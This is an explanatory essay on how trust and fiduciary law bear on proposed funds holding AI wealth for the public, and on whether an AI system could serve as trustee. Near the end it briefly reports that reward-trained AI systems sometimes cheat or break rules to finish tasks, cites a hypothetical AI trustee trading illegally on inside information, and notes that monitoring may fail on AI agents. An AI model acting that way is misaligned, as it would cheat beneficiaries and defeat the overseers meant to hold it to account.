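# What fiduciary and trust law teaches about AI systems holding wealth for all of humanity

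## What is a trust, and who proposes holding AI wealth for everyone?

A trust is an arrangement in which one party holds property and must use it for other people or for a stated purpose. English judges developed trust law over several centuries, largely by settling disputes over family land, and courts in the United States, Australia, India and many other countries adopted and modified it. Trusts now hold pensions, inheritances, investment funds and charitable endowments.

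Since 2020, researchers, AI companies and politicians have proposed something close to a trust on a far larger scale. They expect artificial intelligence to make a few companies extremely rich, perhaps while putting many people out of work, and they want part of the wealth to go into a collective fund, meaning assets held for a whole population or for all people. Whoever runs such a fund controls property meant to benefit others, roughly as a trustee does. An AI system might one day run one. Courts have dealt with many failures by people in that position, so their rules are a reasonable place to start.

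### A small family trust

Ruth owns a flat that brings in rent. She wants her granddaughter Maya to have it, but Maya is six. So Ruth transfers the flat to her brother Tom and signs a document with him that requires him to spend the rent on Maya's schooling and give her the flat when she turns 25. Ruth is the settlor, the person who creates the trust and sets its terms. Tom is the trustee, who holds and manages the property. Maya is the beneficiary.

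Tom has legal ownership of the flat, or title. The land register shows his name, and he signs the leases and deals with the bank. Maya has beneficial ownership, which means the flat's value belongs to her. If Tom goes bankrupt, his creditors cannot take the flat. If he gives it to a friend, Maya can generally get it back. If he sells it to a buyer who had no reason to suspect a trust, she loses her claim to the flat but can still pursue Tom and the money he received. Ruth has given the flat away, and under English law she cannot change her mind unless she kept a power to do so in the trust document. In much of the United States, the default is the opposite.

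Tom also owes Maya fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to use his power over her affairs for her benefit. The duty of loyalty bars him from buying the flat himself, even at a fair price, unless the trust document, the court or a beneficiary old enough to consent allows it. The duty of prudence requires him to insure the flat, repair it and look for reliable tenants. If Ruth had named two grandchildren, one not yet born, he would also owe them a duty of impartiality.

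Courts enforce these duties. An adult acting for Maya can ask a judge to make Tom produce his accounts or repay what he lost through a breach of duty, or to replace him. Without somebody able and willing to go to court, the duties would be little more than advice. A charitable trust, which serves a purpose of public benefit such as the relief of poverty, usually has no particular beneficiary like Maya, so the law makes a public official responsible for enforcement, in many places the attorney general.

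### Contracts, companies and state budgets

Ruth could instead have provided for Maya by contract, paying Tom in return for his promise to support the child. A contract binds the people who make it. Older English law gave Maya no right to sue on a promise between two other people, though modern law often does if they meant her to have one. Even then, she would have only a claim against Tom, and if he went bankrupt she would have to claim alongside his other creditors. In many cases, Ruth and Tom could also agree to cancel the contract.

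A company is a legal person that owns its property, whereas a trust in the English tradition is not a legal person, and its trustee holds title to the property. A company's directors manage it and answer to its shareholders. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, notes in an account of its own governance that only stockholders have the rights to elect, remove and sue directors. Customers and the general public have no such rights, even if a company's founding documents mention them.

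Maya's position would be weaker still in one respect if the money were in a state budget. A government can promise her a school grant, and she may be able to claim it while the law is in force. But no part of the treasury belongs to her, and the next legislature can spend the money on roads. Her main remedy is to vote, once she is old enough.

These differences matter because proposals for sharing AI wealth use words such as "trust", "fund" and "stake" loosely. A proposal's legal form determines whether the public would own anything or could only hope for a payment.

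### The Windfall Clause and the Windfall Trust

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed the earliest detailed design, a contract in which AI companies would voluntarily bind themselves to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous. It roughly defined a "windfall" as annual profits of at least 1% of gross world product, the total output of the world economy.

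Their illustrative formula works like a set of income tax brackets. A company that has signed pays nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. They worked through the case of a company earning $5 trillion in 2060, when they put world output at $268 trillion:

- on the first $268 billion it owes nothing;
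- on the next $2.412 trillion it owes 1%, or $24.12 billion;
- on the remaining $2.32 trillion it owes 20%, or $464 billion.

The total is about $488 billion, a little under a tenth of the profit. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, only Saudi Aramco earned enough to reach even the 1% bracket. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06% of gross world product, so it would have owed nothing.

The scheme deliberately applied only to an unlikely windfall. Directors have to act in the company's interest, and O'Keefe and colleagues argued that American corporate law would let them sign, partly because a promise that would probably never fall due costs little in expectation. This is also the scheme's weak point, because if the windfall did arrive, the company would owe a very large sum and have a strong reason to look for a way out. The small payments in the 1% bracket were one answer to this, since they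 would get the company into the habit of paying and make it harder to argue later that it had never meant to be bound.

In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova doubts that such safeguards are enough. She writes that a company can shift, hide or reinvest its profits, and can put off reaching the threshold indefinitely. O'Keefe and colleagues foresaw part of this and wanted companies to report profits for the whole corporate group, so that profits moved to a subsidiary would still count. Reinvestment is harder to stop, since a company that spends its income on new data centres is doing what investors expect. Yelizarova considers the original clause interesting but probably insufficient now.

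The clause has a further problem under trust law, because a trust needs property and the clause sets none aside when a company signs. The company only promises to share profits that may never come. It makes that promise to a "distributor", the body that would receive the money and pass it on, and the distributor could sue if the company defaulted. Someone the clause is meant to help, such as an unemployed clerk in Lagos, would have no obvious claim unless the contract or the distributor's own rules gave her one.

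The Windfall Trust is an attempt to design the body that would receive the wealth. O'Keefe and colleagues had used the name for one of three sketches in an appendix, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, later took up the work. The institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes a fund that would belong to all of humanity, with everyone born on earth entitled to a share in its capital. Income would go first to the most economically vulnerable, and the long-term aim is an income floor for everyone. In late 2024 the institute was turning the project into a separate non-profit.

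Yelizarova, a founding researcher there, has since set out how a "global dividend" might work, comparing two existing schemes. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, but the statute gives them no ownership, so the state can cut the payment. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays its members from casino revenue. Tribal law protects their entitlement, and children's shares are held in trust until they grow up. Yelizarova wants the global version to give people formal, durable claims, which would put them closer to Maya's position than to that of someone waiting for a grant. She says that how to write such a claim into law for every living person is a central unsolved problem.

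No one has settled where the money would come from, either. Yelizarova considers taxes, payments by companies that automate much of their workforce, and shares in AI companies. Shares have an advantage over pledges of profit because they are already property, and their legal claim on future value is harder to dodge. But someone has to obtain them early, before it is clear which companies to choose. She describes the institution itself as "still experimental".

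### National funds in the United States

Most of the 2026 proposals start from shares, and most are limited to the United States. Their model is the sovereign wealth fund, a pool of investments that a state owns and usually builds from a surplus or a windfall. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) gives the best-known example, Norway's fund, which was built on petroleum revenue and holds well over $2 trillion, more than $390,000 for each citizen.

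OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, proposed its version, a "Public Wealth Fund", in an industrial policy paper on 6 April 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*, 2026). The fund would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, including citizens who own no investments. It would buy long-term assets, including shares in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI's accompanying web page, calls the company's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

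The press later reported a more concrete offer. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*, citing a Financial Times report of July 2026, says OpenAI proposed donating between 1 and 5% of its equity. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had been discussing a government stake with White House officials for more than a year, but they had not agreed on final terms. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) cites the same newspaper for Altman's broader idea that each of the leading AI companies would give the government a 5% stake.

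Senator Bernie Sanders would require large AI companies to give up ten times as much. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June 2026, would impose a one-time tax of 50% on their stock, payable in shares. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* puts the threshold at $200 million in annual sales. A company with other lines of business would have to separate its AI operations so that the public received shares in those operations. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion.

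A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would run it. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission would vote the fund's shares, and Sanders expects it to use those votes to block decisions that hurt the public, such as those that would cause widespread job losses. This goes well beyond the share of returns that OpenAI has in mind. It also creates a conflict for the commissioners, because the payments to the public would depend on the profits of the companies whose plans they are supposed to veto. Sanders puts those payments at about $1,000 a person to begin with.

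The money might be slow to come. According to Roll Call, the bill would authorise yearly appropriations of 5% of the shares' average market value but forbid the fund to sell any shares, so the cash would have to come from company dividends. Sanders conceded that many AI companies make no profit. The fund would also bear half of any fall in the companies' value. His office says that the companies, and not the federal government, would bear such losses, but that is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the shares.

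The fund would leave Americans closer to the recipients of a state budget than to Maya, because Congress would write its terms and a later Congress could rewrite them. Descriptions of who would benefit also vary somewhat. OpenAI writes of citizens, Sanders's office of "everyone in America", and Roll Call of taxpayers. Only some of these descriptions would cover a foreign resident or a child without income. A trustee could not begin work without a clearer definition of the beneficiaries. Sanders also justifies public ownership by saying that AI rests on the collective knowledge of humanity. Yelizarova uses nearly the same premise to argue for paying all of humanity, and it fits her conclusion better than his.

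Neither national plan had become law or produced a fund by the autumn of 2026. Roll Call described the Sanders bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. President Donald Trump has shown interest in public stakes in AI companies, and in 2025 he ordered two departments to draft plans for a wealth fund. But Hornstein, in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*, expected big public pension plans to profit from the AI boom long before any of these ideas was carried out. Zuckerman suspects that the companies like these ideas out of self-interest, since a government that owns part of an industry may regulate it more gently and be keener to shield it from competitors.

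### A company's own fund

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (18 October 2026) announced a Public Benefit Fund with 5% of the company's shares, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add a further 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. The fund might make large donations to non-profit organisations or directly pay "specific populations", which the company has not named. It could reach people in any country, but Anthropic has not promised that everyone will benefit.

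Legally it is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Experts cited in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) say that such a company can pay individuals in ways that an American charity cannot, need not distribute 5% of its assets as a private foundation must, and has to disclose less. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, said that the announcement "reflects more of an intention to do things in the future". In the family example, this is as if Ruth had opened a separate account in her own name and written Maya's name on the folder. Ruth may well spend every penny on Maya, but Maya could not make her do it.

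The sums are large all the same. Anthropic's shares began trading in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, as Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports, and 5% of that is about $75 billion. Pollard still described the fund as a plan. (OpenAI's controlling foundation and the separate trust that helps to choose Anthropic's directors govern companies, and they belong with the question of who could hold an AI steward to account.)

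### Who decides, and who holds title

All these plans concern wealth that comes from AI. Whether an AI system should manage that wealth is a separate question, and three arrangements are possible.

In the first, AI advises the people who manage the fund. They may ask it for forecasts or investment ideas, as Tom might ask a chatbot what rent to charge. Tom still makes the decision and is responsible if it is a bad one.

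In the second, the AI system decides on the investments and payments, while people, a company or a government hold title to the assets. Tom's name stays on the land register, but he follows the system's instructions about what to sign. A court can still summon him, although he may understand little of what he has signed.

In the third, the AI system itself holds title as owner, so the register shows its name instead of Tom's. The law would have to treat the system as capable of owning property.

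An AI steward is an AI system that makes the decisions about a collective fund, rather than only advising on them, whether or not it legally owns the assets. No current proposal includes one. The Sanders bill puts seven commissioners in charge, Anthropic's fund belongs to a company with a human board, and the Windfall Clause relies on distributors that people would set up and run. OpenAI's proposal gives no AI system control of the fund or title to its assets. The Future of Life Institute lists "payout algorithms" among the things a Windfall Trust would need, but a formula for calculating each person's share has a much narrower role than a system that decides what the formula should be.

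The roles of adviser and decision-maker are easier to separate in writing than in practice. Seven commissioners overseeing $7 trillion in shares would have good reason to rely on AI analysis. If the advice were usually better than their own judgement, they might stop rejecting it, and the AI would then be the fund's steward even though no one had voted for that.

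## Can all of humanity be the beneficiary of a trust?

Suppose Ruth had put the flat in trust for everyone alive instead of for Maya. Under English law the trust would almost certainly fail, and Tom would have to give the flat back. A fund for all people would face the same objections if its founders set it up as an ordinary private trust. The founders could avoid most of these objections by choosing another legal form, but each alternative takes something away from the people the fund is for.

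### Someone to enforce the trust

The beneficiary principle requires a private trust to have somebody who can enforce it. Lawyers trace it to *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804–05). VanHofwegen recounts in *Morice v. The Bishop of Durham* that the dispute began with the will of Ann Cracherode, who left the rest of her estate to the bishop in trust for "such objects of benevolence and liberality" as he chose. William Morice, her next of kin, asked the Court of Chancery to declare the gift invalid. Sir William Grant did so in 1804, and Lord Eldon, the Lord Chancellor, agreed on appeal.

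"Benevolence and liberality" covered more than charity. A bishop who bought a rich friend dinner would be acting liberally. So the gift was not a charity that a public official could enforce, and it named nobody who could complain if the bishop spent the money badly. Lord Eldon treated this as a practical problem for the court. A judge has to be able to correct a trustee who misuses the property, and to run the trust if the trustee dies, and both require knowing who or what the money is for.

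A trust for everyone alive satisfies the beneficiary principle on paper, since more than eight billion people could ask a court to enforce it, but they would have little reason to. Anthropic's planned fund, at about $75 billion, would come to roughly $9 per person if it were divided equally among everyone alive. Hardly anyone would sue over $9, and many of the people who most needed the money could not afford to, so there could still be nobody watching the trustee.

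### Who belongs to the class

A settlor must also describe the beneficiaries clearly enough. The leading English case is the House of Lords' *McPhail v Doulton* (1970). In 1941 Bertram Baden had set up a fund for the staff of Matthew Hall & Co. and their relatives and dependants. The trustees could choose who received grants and how much. After Baden died in 1960, his executors argued that the trust deed was void and that the money belonged to his estate.

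They had a good argument under the law of the time. Courts required trustees to be able to list every beneficiary, because a judge who had to take over a trust was expected to divide the money equally, which requires knowing how many people share it. No one could have listed all the relatives of everyone who had worked for Matthew Hall.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, voted three to two to drop the need for a list in trusts of this kind. The new test was whether one can say of any given person that he or she is or is not in the class. Lord Wilberforce, who gave the main speech, thought equal division would make no sense for a fund like Baden's, since tiny payments to a great many people would help nobody. The summary *McPhail v Doulton (on appeal from In re Baden's Deed Trusts)* reproduces his answer that a court should carry out the trust in whatever way best fits the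 settlor's intentions, for example by appointing new trustees or asking representatives of the class to draw up a plan. The Lords sent the case back to a lower court to apply the new test, and the deed eventually survived.

*Private Trusts for Indefinite Beneficiaries*, an American commentary written soon afterwards, noted that nearly all American jurisdictions still used the stricter test for trusts. Many states have since loosened it by statute.

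"Everyone alive" fits the new test well. It is clearer than "relatives", a word that kept Baden's case in court for another two years. Ruth would need to say whether she meant people alive when she signed or people alive at each payment, but Tom could then tell whether any person who came to him qualified.

### A class too large to manage

Lord Wilberforce added that a trust could fail even if the meaning of its words was clear. If the definition was "so hopelessly wide" that the beneficiaries did not form "anything like a class", he said, the trust would be administratively unworkable, and so void. *Re thinking administrative unworkability in discretionary trusts* quotes the passage and his example, a trust for "all the residents of Greater London".

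An English court applied the idea in 1986, in *R v District Auditor, ex parte West Yorkshire Metropolitan County Council*. Parliament was about to abolish the council, which tried to put £400,000 in trust for the county's inhabitants. Lord Justice Lloyd was prepared to assume that "inhabitant" was clear enough, though he thought the point was arguable. But he held that a trust with about two and a half million potential beneficiaries was "quite simply unworkable". The world's population is more than 3,000 times larger.

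He did not say how many people would have been acceptable, and it is not obvious why numbers alone should be a problem. One explanation is that trustees who choose among beneficiaries must first consider the range of candidates, which they cannot sensibly do for millions of people. Another is that the sum was tiny, at 16 pence for each inhabitant. *Re thinking administrative unworkability* makes an argument similar to the second, proposing that courts ask whether a trust is economically viable given what information technology can now do. A large fund with cheap electronic payments might pass that test with far more beneficiaries than the West Yorkshire trust had. But this is a proposal to change the law, so a trustee could not safely rely on it.

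An AI steward would strengthen the case for change, since it might be able to assess millions of applications that no human committee could read. But it would also bring back Lord Eldon's difficulty, because if the steward failed, a judge would have to run the trust or find someone else to do so. A court could not easily take over a trust that only one AI system can administer, however well the system had worked until then.

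Ruth would not avoid the problem by giving everyone an equal, fixed share. That would leave Tom nothing to choose, and *McPhail* relaxed the test only for trusts in which the trustees choose. The old requirement of a complete list still applies to fixed shares, because Tom cannot work out one share without knowing how many beneficiaries there are. No complete register of living people exists, and many births go unrecorded. This is a difficulty for the version of the Windfall Trust in which everyone born on earth is entitled to a share of the capital.

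She could also give Tom a power to pay people without any duty to do so. English judges have been much less strict about powers. In *Re Hay's Settlement Trusts* (1981), Sir Robert Megarry accepted a power to benefit almost anyone in the world. Tom would have to consider from time to time whether to use it, but nobody could make him pay. The deed would also have to name somebody to receive whatever he did not give away, and that person would be the real beneficiary.

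### A charitable trust

A settlor who wants to benefit a very large group usually uses a charitable trust. In *Gibbs v Harding* (2007), both sides accepted that a trust for a changing body of people, such as the inhabitants of a locality, could take effect only as a charity, if at all. A charitable trust needs no list of beneficiaries and can help any number of people. Another judgment, published by The National Archives, concerns the National Fund, a British charity from the 1920s meant to help pay off the national debt. Everyone in the country stood to gain from the fund, although nobody owned any part of it.

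A trust for a large public must also have a purpose that the law accepts as charitable, such as relieving poverty or advancing education, and must pursue it for the public benefit. In 1955 the House of Lords refused to treat a trust of land for the well-being of people living in part of east London as a charity, even though some of the benefits were arguably open to all residents. The judges refused largely because promoting people's social well-being was too vague a purpose.

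An equal dividend for all of humanity would have a similar problem, because much of it would go to people who are not poor, including billionaires. The Windfall Trust's plan to start by paying the most economically vulnerable people looks like a charitable purpose, but its promise of a capital share for everyone does not. A single English charity could not have both purposes, because all of a charity's purposes must be charitable.

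A fund limited to poverty, health and education could still do enormous good. The unemployed clerk in Lagos could apply for a grant, but she would own none of the fund and would generally have no right to sue. In the United States, suing is the job of the state attorney general, whom Jotwell, an American journal of legal reviews, describes as "representing society at large". If a global fund were based in Delaware, an attorney general elected only by Delaware's voters would represent all of humanity.

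### A purpose trust

A settlor can also try to create a trust with no beneficiaries. A non-charitable purpose trust exists to achieve an aim, and no person owns an interest in it. English courts have mostly refused to uphold such trusts, for the reason given in *Morice*, though they tolerate a few exceptions, such as trusts for the care of graves and pets.

Since the late 1980s, several offshore territories and many American states have passed statutes that allow purpose trusts. Bermuda passed an early one in 1989. The statutes commonly address the problem in *Morice*, that no beneficiary can make the trustee comply, by requiring or permitting the appointment of an enforcer who can. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, is also a purpose trust.

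Under one of these statutes, Ruth could direct Tom to use the rent "to raise the incomes of the poorest people alive" and appoint a friend to check that he did. No court would need to ask whether humanity is a workable class, because humanity would not be the beneficiary. But if Tom and the friend got on well, they could do more or less as they liked. A Cayman Islands law of 1997 goes furthest. It lets a settlor name people as well as purposes, but only enforcers can sue to uphold the trust. A fund under that law could name every human being as a beneficiary, but being a beneficiary would not entitle any of them to sue the trustee.

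Crawford (2026), in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, reports that these statutes have led American law to permit trusts for animals and for cryopreserved remains, and thinks it most likely also permits trusts for the perpetual upkeep of AI companions. She argues that the beneficiary principle was a device for enforcement, which made sure that somebody with a legal claim could monitor the trustee, and was never a general theory of what trusts are for. On this reading, purpose trusts developed in response to real limits in the old rule.

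Crawford nevertheless worries about the result. She writes that as the law has moved from protecting beneficiaries to carrying out settlors' wishes, it has displaced the people who held rights and concentrated discretion in trustees. She would give purpose trusts a different name and classification, and subject them to stricter fiduciary duties and more oversight. She also wants limits on how long they last and how much property they can tie up.

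Her reading of the principle is helpful to anyone designing a fund for humanity. If the principle is meant to ensure that somebody can monitor the trustee and go to court, the founders need an independent, well-funded enforcer who can see the accounts, and perhaps several, rather than a list of eight billion names. Her proposed limits are much less helpful. A cap on resources would exclude a collective fund almost by definition, and a time limit would rule out a permanent one. She is writing mainly about private settlors who lock up wealth for their own projects, so a fund meant for everybody might deserve an exception. But it would also involve more money and more displaced people than a trust for a pet, which is a reason for the stricter duties and oversight even if the limits do not apply.

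### A fund created by law

Legislatures do not have to satisfy *McPhail*. A parliament can set up a fund for any group it likes, define the members, and give each of them a right to payment. It can also create a public register and an inspector. But a later parliament can undo this, and governments that have held wealth for whole peoples have a mixed record. A national statute also cannot bind other countries, a serious limitation for a fund meant for everyone.

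A treaty can reach further, and under the terms of one, some property already belongs to all of humanity. In a speech on 1 November 1967, Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed that the seabed beyond national borders could be the "common heritage of humankind". The United Nations' *Mineral resources* traces the later law to that speech. States wrote the idea into the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which opened for signature in 1982 and came into force in 1994.

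The convention's core provisions, in the United Nations' *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area*, read rather like a trust deed. "The Area" means the deep seabed outside any country's jurisdiction. No state or person may claim ownership of it. All rights in its resources are "vested in mankind as a whole", on whose behalf the International Seabed Authority acts. The Authority must provide for equitable sharing of financial and other economic benefits, with particular regard to developing countries.

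Unlike Tom, the Authority does not hold title. The treaty gives the rights to mankind and the Authority manages them, which makes it closer to a guardian than to an English trustee. The bigger difference is who can complain. The Authority's members are states. *Summary of the Thirty-first Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (Tsioumanis, Davenport and Ovalle, 2026) counts 172 of them, along with the European Union and a few others. All members sit in the Assembly, but a 36-member Council does much of the detailed work, and some of its seats are reserved for the countries that have invested most in seabed mining or import the most of the metals involved. A trustee with such interests would usually have to explain them to a judge.

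States, the Authority and mining contractors can bring disputes to a special chamber of the international tribunal for the law of the sea, but ordinary members of mankind cannot, even though they own the common heritage that the Authority guards. Two companies that want to mine it have already taken the Authority to court. In May 2026 Nauru Ocean Resources and Tonga Offshore Mining asked the chamber to suspend an inquiry into whether contractors were complying with their obligations. In July the chamber ordered the Authority to give them information about the inquiry's procedures, and the wider case continued.

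### What mankind has received so far

Nobody has received any money from seabed mining under the treaty, because no mining has taken place. *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, a Mongabay analysis carried by The Maritime Executive in October 2026, reported that no company had applied to the Authority for permission to begin commercial extraction. The Authority has issued exploration licences for 25 years, but its members are still negotiating the rules for extraction. By July 2026, 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a pause.

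The rules for sharing the proceeds are at an even earlier stage. The trade press report *ISA rules leave seabed mining stuck without benefit sharing* dates the first draft framework to 2024, about five decades after negotiators took up the idea. In July 2025 the Assembly of the International Seabed Authority recommended developing a "Common Heritage Fund" as one possible way to distribute income. A consultant, Cooper, then wrote *A Framework for the Common Heritage Fund*.

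The International Seabed Authority's *Report of the Finance Committee* (2026) records that the committee considered his framework over the summer. The committee discussed whether the fund should distribute money directly or indirectly and what conditions to place on the states that received it. It agreed to base future work on draft regulations from 2024, and the Authority's Council then asked it to continue. Members of the Assembly wanted other mechanisms considered too, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 29 July 2026*.

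There may not be much to share. Early income would go first to the Authority's running costs and to compensating developing countries whose own mines lost business. Tsioumanis and colleagues quote one delegate who feared that the Authority would earn "little money". In *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area*, Bombaka and Tippet (2026) compared the Finance Committee's proposals of 2022 to 2025 with the treaty's promise of material benefits, especially for developing countries, and were uncertain whether the proposals would fulfil it. Greenpeace, which campaigns against seabed mining, commissioned their study, but the delegate also had doubts.

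The treaty form is only partly to blame, because diplomats have little reason to settle how to divide money that does not exist. A fund holding AI shares would have something to divide from the start. But the seabed negotiators chose the easier task of dividing money among states. A fund that promised payments to individuals would have to find them all or rely on their governments to pass the money on.

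The treaty's other weakness is that the United States never joined. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under a 1980 American law. Mongabay found that companies had applied for or obtained American rights to an area in the Pacific's main mining zone about half the size of the one already designated internationally for mining. Some of the American applications overlap with areas that the Authority reserves to benefit developing countries. The Authority's secretary-general has called any unilateral mining a violation of international law. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that the company, whose subsidiaries include the two contractors suing the Authority, expected an American decision by mid-December.

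A treaty on AI wealth could fail in the same way, and probably faster. Most current proposals would draw on American companies, so the United States could keep the most valuable assets out of the fund by declining to sign.

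## Can an AI system be a trustee?

Under present law, an AI system cannot be a trustee. A trustee must be able to own property, defend a lawsuit and hand the property over if removed by a judge. Only a legal person can do these things, and AI systems are not legal persons. If Ruth had named an AI system in the trust document instead of Tom, the transfer would probably have had no effect because there was no legal person to receive the flat, and she would still own it. If she had named it in her will, a court would probably have appointed a person or a trust company instead.

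### Who counts as a legal person

A legal person is anything the law treats as having rights and duties of its own. Human beings qualify automatically, and companies qualify because legislatures decided they should. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, gives temples in India and a river in New Zealand as further examples, so the concept does not exclude software. He concludes that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but that none is required to and none should for now.

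He worries mainly that people would use an AI person to escape blame. A company's decisions can be traced to human managers and shareholders, but the developers of an AI person could say that the machine had acted on its own. A court could order the AI to pay compensation, but the order would be "an empty formality" if the AI owned nothing. A trustee may have legal title to a great deal of property and hold none of it for its own benefit, so an AI system with title to a $7 trillion fund might have no money of its own to repay a loss.

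Some American states have already ruled out AI trustees. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah, and counts at least nine states whose legislatures have passed or considered such a law. The Idaho and Utah statutes stop courts, agencies and lawmakers from recognising AI systems as persons, according to Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026). A legislature can repeal its own statute, so The Regulatory Review's objection that such laws close the question permanently is a little strong.

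An Ohio bill, the General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, would bar AI systems from owning, controlling or holding title to property, and would void their appointment as company directors or managers. It would also attribute all assets "managed" by an AI system to whoever is responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. The drafters presumably wanted to stop people from using AI systems to hide their own money. But read literally, the clause could treat a fund meant for the public as the property of the company that ran the software. A court would probably avoid that reading, but a fund's founders would not want to depend on that. The Ohio House's *House Bill 469* listed the bill as still in committee.

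An AI trustee might still be removable even if it had legal personality. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) argues that American law would allow AI systems to be reversibly shut down even if they had fundamental rights.

### Solum's three stages

*Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, by the American law professor Lawrence Solum (1992), considered an AI trustee before anyone could build one. Solum wanted to discuss whether machines can think in a setting where the answer would have practical consequences. He imagined an expert system, a program that imitates the reasoning of human specialists, gradually taking over a trustee's work.

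At stage one, the program does the routine work of placing investment orders, paying the beneficiaries, filing the tax return and changing the payments when somebody dies. A human trustee still decides how to invest and checks that the program has followed the terms of the trust.

At stage two, programs have become better investors than people. Settlors start to instruct their trustees to follow the program's advice, perhaps because trusts tend to do worse when their trustees overrule it. One human trustee can look after thousands or tens of thousands of trusts. She signs the documents the program prepares and charges a fee, but spends almost no time on any one trust. If a beneficiary sues, she refers the dispute to her lawyers, and eventually the program writes the referral letter.

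Stage three begins when a settlor names the program as trustee instead of a human. He may want to save the fee, or he may worry that a human trustee would steal the money or lose it by overruling the program.

Solum separated two meanings of "capable", legal capacity and practical competence. A person can have the first without the second. The American restatement of trust law that he used, a lawyers' summary of the rules, allowed infants and people it called insane to be trustees, although a court could remove them. They had legal capacity because they were persons. A machine does not have capacity on that basis, so Solum asked whether it could do the job well enough to give the law a reason to let it try. He began with an easy case, a trust that holds only publicly traded investments and has clear instructions for paying out the income.

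### Compensation and punishment

A trustee who loses money through carelessness has to repay it, and one who steals may go to prison. An AI system might be unable to do either, a worry Solum called the responsibility objection.

He argued that insurance could repay a beneficiary's losses if the AI system could buy it at a reasonable price. Repaying losses is the main purpose of liability for carelessness. He thought the insurance might even cost less than a human trustee's.

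Insurers can offer affordable cover because most of their customers do not have accidents at the same time. Human trustees mostly make mistakes separately, but AI trustees might not. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank points out that many AI entities may run on the same underlying model, so one defect can cause harm through all of them at once. Zucca adds that such entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split a business among many of them and leave each with very little money to pay claims.

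A collective fund would have a simpler problem, since no insurer could repay the loss of a large part of $7 trillion. Solum's answer, insurance, still works reasonably well for family trusts that use a variety of AI systems, but it offers very little protection to a nation that has put its wealth under a single system.

Solum found punishment a harder problem. Insurance may not cover deliberate wrongdoing, and nobody can jail a program. He replied that the force of this objection depends on why we punish. If the aim is to deter theft, there is no need to threaten a program that cannot steal, and its honesty is a reason to prefer it to a person. If the aim is to give wrongdoers what they deserve, a program does not seem to be the kind of thing that deserves anything. If the aim is to teach the public about a trustee's responsibilities, switching off a program would not teach them much. He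 admitted that the last two aims leave the question unclear, but pointed out that courts already punish companies without being sure that a company can deserve it.

Solum's assumption that a trustee program could not steal has aged worse than his other assumptions about machines. He stipulated that its makers had programmed it to carry out the purposes of the trust. Developers now train AI systems on enormous numbers of examples and reward them for successful results, and the systems sometimes break rules or cheat to finish a task. Solum did allow for something like this in a footnote, which now looks more realistic than his main text. In it, a trustee program discovers that other AI systems have inside information and trades on it illegally.

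Deterrence therefore matters again, but it may be hard to achieve. Kolt (2026) warns that the usual methods of keeping an agent honest (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) might not work on AI agents that act very fast and make decisions people cannot interpret.

### The Imperial Russian bonds

Solum's other objection, the judgment objection, was that following a program, however elaborate, is different from exercising judgment. He took his best example from the Restatement. A man leaves money in trust and directs the trustee to invest it in bonds of the Imperial Russian government. After a revolution, the new government refuses to honour the bonds. A court will tell the trustee to stop buying them. Solum pictured an expert system that kept buying them and treated the low prices as bargains.

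Solum considered three solutions. The settlor could write broader instructions, for instance by allowing investments on any major exchange, but no one can foresee everything. The trust could pass to a human if the program detected that it could not carry out the terms. However, the program might not detect a problem if it could still buy the bonds. Finally, the program might be able to handle new situations in general, but researchers would first have to solve the "frame problem", which is roughly the difficulty of getting a machine to work out which facts matter when circumstances change. Solum did not expect programs to have this ability soon.

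AI systems now have it, at least for cases as plain as Solum's. A leading system in late 2026 that could read the news would recognise that the bonds were worthless and could draft the application to the court. Unannounced changes are harder to notice. In another footnote, Solum described a school supported by a trust in a neighbourhood that had become too dangerous for the pupils. He suggested that an AI trustee might keep funding the school as the children left, and feel some satisfaction at the rise in spending per pupil. A current system would very likely recognise the mistake if asked. It is less certain that the system would raise the question itself after nine years of reports in which every figure looked healthy.

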